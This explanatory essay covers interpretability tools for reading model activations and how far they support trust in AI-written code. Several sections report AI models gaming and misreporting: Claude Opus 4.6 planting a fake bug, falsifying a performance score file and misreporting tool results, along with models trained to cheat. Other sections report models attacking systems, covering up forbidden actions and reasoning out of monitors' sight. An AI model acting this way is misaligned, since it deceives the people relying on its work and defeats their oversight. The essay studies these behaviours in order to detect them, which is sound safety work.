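Most experiments on code used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the programs were functions of a few lines. Programmers now give much larger models tasks that take hours and involve a whole repository. These models read files, run commands and revise their own edits, so they may write a line because of something they read thousands of tokens earlier. We can learn little about such decisions from the planning study on Gemma-2-2B.

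Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, so most of the evidence about what happens inside them comes from the companies that sell them. In 2026, Anthropic published two tools that describe activations in words and tried both on its own Claude models.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the output matrix U directly to a middle-layer activation, which fails when the middle layers store a concept in a form that later layers still have to translate. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate that translation with a method they call the Jacobian lens:

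1. They run a prompt through the model and calculate how a tiny change to the activation x at one layer and position would change the final layer's vector, both there and at every later position. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. They average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix J per layer. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.
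3. For a new activation, they calculate a score for every token and list the highest.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

scores = U J x

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a middle layer stores "bug" in the first, so that x = (2, 0), but U computes the score for "bug" from the second. The logit lens gives "bug" a score of 0. If raising the first number by 1 raises the second number of the final vector by 0.9 on average, the Jacobian lens gives "bug" a score of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Because J includes effects on later positions, a high score means that the model is poised to output the word at some point, though not necessarily next.

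Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic has since surpassed. In one test, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. This changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

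The lens can also show the steps of a short calculation. When Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing one planned rhyme with another also changed the word before the rhyme, which is evidence of backward planning in a much larger model than Qwen-3 14B.

Swapping number words worked much less well. In 48 attempts at normal strength, the model never switched to the intended answer when asked about simple relations between numbers. It may process small numbers in some way that the lens doesn't capture, or represent them along different directions from those for the number words. Either would be a serious gap for code, where mistakes are often off-by-one errors.

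### What does the lens show when a model works on code?

In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model reads a function that deletes entries from a Python dictionary while looping over it, which Python doesn't allow. They used an extension of the lens, trained on Haiku 4.5, that produces short phrases. At the indentation before the function's `return`, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". These identify the bug and roughly match the error message, although Python would report a RuntimeError, not a TypeError. When the researchers let the model continue the text, it wrote the expected `return d`.

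This is more specific than any of the error signals in smaller models, which at best predicted that a program would fail. But the model was reading somebody else's code, and a single example can't show how often such phrases would appear for working code. The extension's phrases also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations on average, after an adjustment for how the activations normally vary.

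Other examples come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one session, the model had to find a bug in an operating system kernel. When it failed, it decided to plant a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another session, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

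These readings come from long coding sessions with a commercial model, a setting that small-model studies can't reach. However, the researchers chose these cases and already knew what the model had done in them. A monitoring tool that covered every session would have to pick out the same words from millions of readings, many of them from legitimate work that involves fake data or test doubles.

A more systematic test used the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave four versions of it 40 ordinary coding prompts, started each answer with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens at that point. Almost none appeared in an ordinary comparison version. The words were common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, more common after reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, and less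 common after safety training.

The words appeared even when the task was to write a check for credit card numbers, with no tests to game, and they also appeared in the version trained only on the documents. So they may reflect an association between coding and cheating more than an intention to cheat in that answer. They could help developers notice that a model's training has gone wrong, but not identify which of its programs to reject.

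The researchers also tested whether words of this kind affect a model's reports to its user. They took 27 records of agents that had failed to find a bug and planted one, and had Haiku 4.5 continue each with a progress report. They then trained the model to write about its principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. The test included no interruptions, but the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real. Removing 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model's. So concepts that the lens can read influence how a model reports on its coding work, though the test didn't measure effects on the code.

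### What the lens leaves out

The directions that the lens reads account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that they matter most when a model has to report something or combine it with other knowledge. When the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both kinds of task, but only naming the language and the author depended on it.

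Writing a familiar loop may be more like continuing the Spanish passage than naming the language. Many of the sparse autoencoder features that the lens missed concerned syntax and bookkeeping, including one that responded to the variable in a loop that counts down. The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position and tested the model on 14 tasks. Performance hardly dropped on classification and simple factual questions, but it nearly collapsed on two-step reasoning. None of the tasks involved writing code, so we don't know how much writing code depends on what the lens can read.

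The lens can also show what a model has been told to think about, even when it isn't true of the text. In one experiment, the prompt asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a separate probe for Python code, with the lens directions removed, barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python. If a request describes a program as secure, the word "secure" in the lens might likewise come from the request rather than the code.

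The design of the lens imposes other limits. Each direction stands for a single token, so longer terms appear in pieces. A list of words also doesn't show how they are related, so "delete", "key" and "list" could describe several different operations. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense to the researchers. They don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised bad behaviour might not involve any concept the lens reads.

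Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a later version, the J++ lens, which improves the readings but has most of the same limits. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. They report, as a preliminary result, that it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They also released their code and lenses, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so outside researchers could use it to study larger models than most of those in the code experiments.

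### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy receives an activation x in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description.
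2. The second copy, which has fewer layers, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation as x̂.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reproduction, while the second learns to reproduce activations better.

They score the result by

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − m|²)

where m is the average activation. Always guessing m would score 0, and a perfect reproduction would score 1. If the squared distance from m averages 10 and the squared error averages 3, the score is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

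This score doesn't measure whether the description is true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, then penalised the first copy for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Its descriptions became more informative during training, but they still contain false statements.

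The description for the carrot couplet included the planned "rabbit", but it also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request to fix a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. The researchers report that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A description that gets only the theme right may be enough for a poem, but in a program it could name the wrong variable and send a developer to the wrong line.

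The test that changed the rabbit to a mouse gives some evidence that the description reflects what the model uses. The researchers steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The method was more clearly useful in an audit of early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating small cues as signs that the user's first language wasn't English. In five such conversations, the other language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the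 answer in its original language. The researchers needed the descriptions only as a lead, because they could then check the training data directly. The same approach might help explain why coding models choose Python or NumPy so often.

Two other cases are closer to the work of coding agents. The researchers used the method to investigate how Opus 4.6 misreported the results of tool calls (an agent's requests to other software). In training records from Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, they found signs that the model had reasoned, without writing it down, about how its answers would be graded. They also gave the method to an AI agent investigating the model Marks and colleagues had trained with a hidden objective. The agent found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

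Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens better grounded than natural language autoencoders, because researchers calculate it directly from the model's responses to small changes. The autoencoders can express relations between concepts, but they take more compute to run and their output can include made-up details. Neither method shows which attention heads located a function's definition, or how the model got from that definition to a particular argument.

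### Do features and attribution graphs scale?

Attribution graphs address that second kind of question, but they explain one token at a time. Even on short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them in only a minority of cases. Errors would also accumulate over a long task. If a researcher's account of each decision had an independent 80% chance of being right, an account of ten linked decisions would have only an 11% chance of being entirely right (0.8¹⁰).

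Sparse autoencoders lose information too. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that when a leading autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do accurately, and autoencoders may have improved since. But the loss averaged over all tokens may understate the problem for code, where few tokens involve a real choice.

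These methods may also find patterns where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper cites similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

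They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. This would have helped in several of the code studies, such as the search for plans in Gemma-2-2B, whose results probably include some coincidences. Larger models have more combinations of feature, layer and position, so the risk of accepting coincidences grows unless researchers correct for it.

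Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together for lack of space. His main example is InceptionV1, an old image model that seemed to support that idea because researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, they could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in that layer.

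If Cammarata's working hypothesis about language models is right, researchers could study the neurons directly and avoid the losses that autoencoders introduce. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still need to explain how billions of connections between neurons and attention heads combine to choose a line of code.

### Reading an error and correcting it

Developers can't always use a good reading of a model to fix its mistakes, though the reading would be most useful if they could. When Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma-2-2B with its best feature for correct code, the steering broke more programs than it repaired.

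One reason may be that most of a concept's representation has little effect on what the model says about it. Gurnee and colleagues took directions for concepts such as animals and languages, found without the lens, and split each into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Yet swapping one concept for another along that part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder at the same strength. A probe could therefore read a concept accurately from the remainder even though steering along the remainder would have very little effect.

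Choosing features more carefully may therefore solve part of the problem. In the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Researchers could use those connections to choose among several features that all seem to represent a bug. But a feature that reliably changes the output can still make it worse, so they would have to run the resulting programs to check whether steering had repaired them.

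### Reasoning that models don't write out

Two of the largest research teams in the field have changed their aims in response to these difficulties. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical safety problems directly. It now chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and judges methods by measured results. The team had earlier reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

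Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on higher-level descriptions of how models think. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier.

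The change also reflects how models now behave. Developers have relied heavily on a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could become less effective as the systems develop.

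A developer may therefore see less of why a model chose a particular algorithm or interface. A written plan can omit the real reason for a choice, but the developer can at least compare the plan with the program. If a model can make the same choice well without writing anything, only its activations record how it did so.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that some of this hidden reasoning may be readable. Removing the concepts that the lens reads hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on maths problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. A model that writes less may therefore depend more on those concepts, in which case the lens could show more of its reasoning. This still needs testing on programming and on newer models such as Mythos 5.2. With enough training, a model might also learn to do some of these steps automatically, and the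 lens would miss them.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. The company also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This work and Goodfire's probes for reward hacking show that companies can apply such methods to very large models. But Lindsey says the monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

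## What does the opacity mean for trusting generated code?

Most developers who use a model's code can't read its activations, so they have to judge the code in other ways. Trust in a program can rest on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gives the right output for the inputs tried | Every other input, and any quality without a test |
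| Human review | The code is clear, fits the project and does what the user wanted | Subtle errors, especially in large changes |
| Formal proof | The code has a stated property for every possible input | Properties that nobody stated, and mistakes in the statement |
| The model's explanation | Claims and assumptions that a person can check | Reasons that the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Internal evidence | Signs of a flaw or a shortcut in the activations | Flaws that leave no readable sign, and often the cause of those that do |

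The `is_even` function with special cases for 4 and 7 passes its tests. A reviewer would notice the trick in six lines of code, but could easily miss it in a change of 2,000 lines. The function doesn't return true for every even number, so an attempt to prove that it does would fail. The model's explanation might mention the special cases or leave them out.

### Does the explanation describe what the model did?

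An explanation is the easiest of these to get, because the developer only has to ask. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal computation. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as "near 92", using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other handled only the last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

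When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced how the model produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped the circuits that do the adding.

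The schoolbook method does give 95, so the model's explanation correctly justifies the answer even though the model didn't get the answer that way. A developer who wants to know whether a loop will end can check the model's argument without knowing how the model came up with it. But to predict whether the model will treat the next file the same way, or to find out whether it had another reason for adding a line, the developer needs to know what actually caused the model to write the code.

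In another of their examples, which is closer to programming, the model correctly completed `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. Features for 4 + 5 supplied the 9 for the multiplication, but also pushed the model towards answering "9" straight away. "Add, then multiply" is a fair description of this, but it omits the push towards 9, which is a likely source of mistakes.

No published study seems to have compared a model's explanation of its own code with its circuits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives a general reason to doubt such explanations. It argues that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make the answer worse, so a model asked to explain its code may write different code than it otherwise would have.

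*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion by testing instead whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the arithmetic example, because someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the 1 would still predict most of its sums correctly. An explanation can therefore help predict what a model will do even when it misdescribes how the model does it.

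For coding agents, the best evidence is about the reasoning they write as they work. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) linked false claims in this reasoning to defects in the agents' changes. Most of the false claims named the right parts of the code but were wrong about what those parts did or how much of the code a change would affect. When the researchers corrected a key claim in a single message before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, typically by revising about 13 lines.

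The researchers say this confirms that the claims caused the defects. But correcting a claim also tells the agent where to look, so the agent might have fixed the defect even if the claim hadn't caused it. The result is more useful as practical advice, since checking an agent's claims about existing code is a good way to find and fix its errors. It won't find all of them, because some defects were in edits that the agent never discussed in its reasoning or that contradicted that reasoning.

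### Do explanations give developers false confidence?

Good writing can make wrong answers more convincing. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kabir and colleagues of questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Language models' answers to these questions often contained incorrect information, but users could still prefer them because they were well written. In another study cited there, people liked automatically generated explanations of software for their clarity and tone, even though some were irrelevant or wrong.

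Poor explanations can also make a model worse at repairing code. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) scored three language models' explanations of why programs had failed. Repairs succeeded more often with the highest-scoring explanations, and with the lowest-scoring ones they could succeed less often than with no explanation. Bugs that are hard to explain may also be hard to fix, so the quality of the explanation may account for only part of this difference.

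One alternative is to work out an explanation from the model's predictions instead of asking for one. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, look for the smallest set r of earlier tokens that would lead the model to write the same next token w:

most likely token given r = w

CodeQ, a method from Palacio and colleagues, starts with an empty set of tokens and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the token the model wrote. If the model has just written `else`, a developer would expect the set to include the matching `if`. A set made up of line breaks, or the word "if" from an English sentence in the prompt, would suggest the model was relying on something irrelevant. Palacio and colleagues found, for example, that the word "at" in a prompt had a large influence on conditional statements.

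Participants in the CodeQ user study found its explanations readable and informative, and the researchers conclude that CodeQ promotes "a fair level of trust and distrust". But a developer can find an explanation informative and still misjudge the code. To test whether developers' confidence is warranted, a study would have to count how much good code they accept and how much bad code they reject, with and without the explanations. CodeQ also requires adapting the model to handle text with missing tokens, and the adapted model may not behave exactly like the original.

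### What is an internal alarm worth?

A probe for faulty code could serve as an alarm that tells reviewers where to look. Suppose that 5% of changes are bad, and that the probe flags 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 are bad and the probe flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 good changes. The share of flags that are right is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

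so about seven flags in ten are false alarms, although the probe is right about most changes. Among the 865 changes it doesn't flag, 10 are bad, or about 1.2%.

Whether a flag is worth a reviewer's time depends on the cost of letting a bad change through. If a review takes c hours and a bad change costs L hours to deal with later, a review pays for itself when

(chance that the change is bad) × L > c

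For a review that takes half an hour and always catches a bad change, this gives:

| Change to review | Chance that it is bad | Worth reviewing if a bad change costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | 1.7 hours |
| Any change, if there is no probe | 5% | 10 hours |
| Not flagged | 1.2% | 43 hours |

If a bad change sets the team back five hours, reviewing the flagged changes is worthwhile, but reviewing every change is not. If a bad change could leak customers' data, the team should review every change and use the probe only to decide which ones to read first. If reviewers notice only half of the bad changes, all the thresholds double.

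The benefit also depends heavily on how common bad changes are. If 1% of changes were bad, about 7% of the changes flagged by the same probe would actually be bad, compared with two-thirds if 20% were bad.

Current probes probably can't match these assumed rates. In the best-controlled result on code correctness, a probe on gpt-oss-20b picked the correct program from a pair 78% of the time. If the scores for correct and incorrect programs followed bell curves of equal width, a probe that accurate would catch only about 42% of bad changes at the assumed false-alarm rate, and about 18% of the changes it flagged would actually be bad.

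Teams also need to measure the 5% after the tests have run, because a reviewer gains little from a flag on code that has already failed. Most correctness probes were trained on test results, so they may be best at finding errors that tests would catch anyway. How well they find other errors is mostly unknown.

Sending the flags to the coding agent instead of a person would save the reviewer's time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives some reason to think this would help. The researchers gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that completed most of the individual requests completed only about half of the chains, and fewer than two in five without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. Verified agent code was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. The problems came from mistakes that the agents didn't notice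 and then built on.

Telling the agent once that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, while a fresh start without that information didn't. An internal alarm could supply this message before later work depended on the mistake. However, agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. If 70% of the alarms were false, an agent might break working code in response.

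### Checking without understanding

Some people would argue that trusting generated code doesn't require looking inside the model, because they can check what it produces. The best example comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, and mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood it.

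They could do this because the proof was written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people had confirmed:

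1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it.

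Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a dishonest proof could add an axiom that assumes the result.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models helped people find a number of them during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being told to. Breitner's own checker, one of those used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

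Checking the code gives stronger evidence than any reading of Claude's activations could. If the checks are sound, it doesn't matter whether the model was guessing, copying or trying to deceive.

The same method works for programs. A developer can state that `is_even(n)` returns true exactly when some whole number k satisfies n = 2k, and a checker will reject the version with special cases. For larger programs, the hard part is writing the right statement. Suppose a developer requires only that a sorting function's output be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

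Experts make similar mistakes in mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is easy to spot, but for one result about finite groups, Buzzard estimates that readers would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure it was stated correctly. Of 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said it did, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily assume so.

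A valid proof also doesn't establish that the file containing it is safe to run. Before compiling 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard isolated them from the rest of the computer in case they deleted files or did other harm. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy that couldn't execute any code.

### What nobody thought to state

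People who hold the opposing view point out that tests and proofs cover only what someone thought to write down, and that much of what developers want from code is never written down. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' changes that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

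The FrontierCode benchmark is meant to measure this gap directly. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Introducing FrontierCode* as the first to test whether a maintainer would merge a change into the project. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. The requests are informal, and a model should infer unstated requirements, such as reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that would catch real bugs. If a request describes a bug that also exists in similar code nearby, a thorough change should fix it in both places.

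A change's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any blocking criterion. At the launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes, because a change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points on others.

These results show that passing tests is poor evidence of good code, but they don't show that the solution is to understand the model. FrontierCode measures maintainability entirely from the code. It could do this because more than 20 experienced maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their expectations into criteria. Few teams could do that for every change, so most rely on ordinary review.

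Ordinary code review also misses problems. In 80% of the benchmark's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the real project accepted, and closer checking often revealed subtle problems in the accepted versions. In one case, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security vulnerability in code that the project's maintainers had accepted.

Evidence from inside the model could help most where neither tests nor reviewers know what to look for. A flaw that does harm only on a certain date could pass every test and look innocent to a reviewer. If a readable sign of sabotage appeared in the model's activations as it wrote the flaw, that might be the only warning. So far, researchers have decoded some security flaws and a few striking cases of deception, but nobody has measured how often such a sign would appear for a flaw that tests and reviewers had missed. The case for such evidence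 is weaker for maintainability, because whatever makes code hard to maintain is in the code itself.

### Who can use internal evidence now?

Only the company behind a commercial model can collect evidence from inside it, so the model's written claims are more useful to developers. If an agent writes that a function never returns an empty list, the developer can write a test for that. Agents most often make mistakes about how existing code behaves or what their changes will do, so claims about these are the ones to check first.

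A developer using an open model could train a probe on their own project's past changes, labeled by whether they caused problems. They would need to test the probe on changes it wasn't trained on, because correctness signals often weaken on new tasks and languages. The test set must be large if bad changes are rare. If 5% of changes are bad, a test set of 400 contains only 20 bad ones, and a measured detection rate of 80% could be wrong by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

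A flag is useful to a reviewer for deciding what to read first or most closely. A missing flag isn't a reason to approve a change, and reading a random sample of unflagged changes would show what the probe tends to miss. When the agent's reasoning is available, *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* suggests tracing each edit back to the reasoning behind it. An edit with no stated reason deserves a closer look even if it passes the tests.

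An auditor investigating an incident or a model has more time and may have access to the model. With that access, the auditor can use a description of an activation as a lead, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. The auditor would still need to confirm the lead by checking the training data or the code, or by running a controlled experiment.

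Auditors also need records. *TraceCoder* (2026) observes that coding agents usually discard the history of writing, testing and fixing that led to the final code, and proposes storing that history for each snippet. If the record also includes the exact model version and all the text in its context, anyone with the weights can recompute the activations later. Only the company can do this for a commercial model, so an outside auditor depends on its cooperation.
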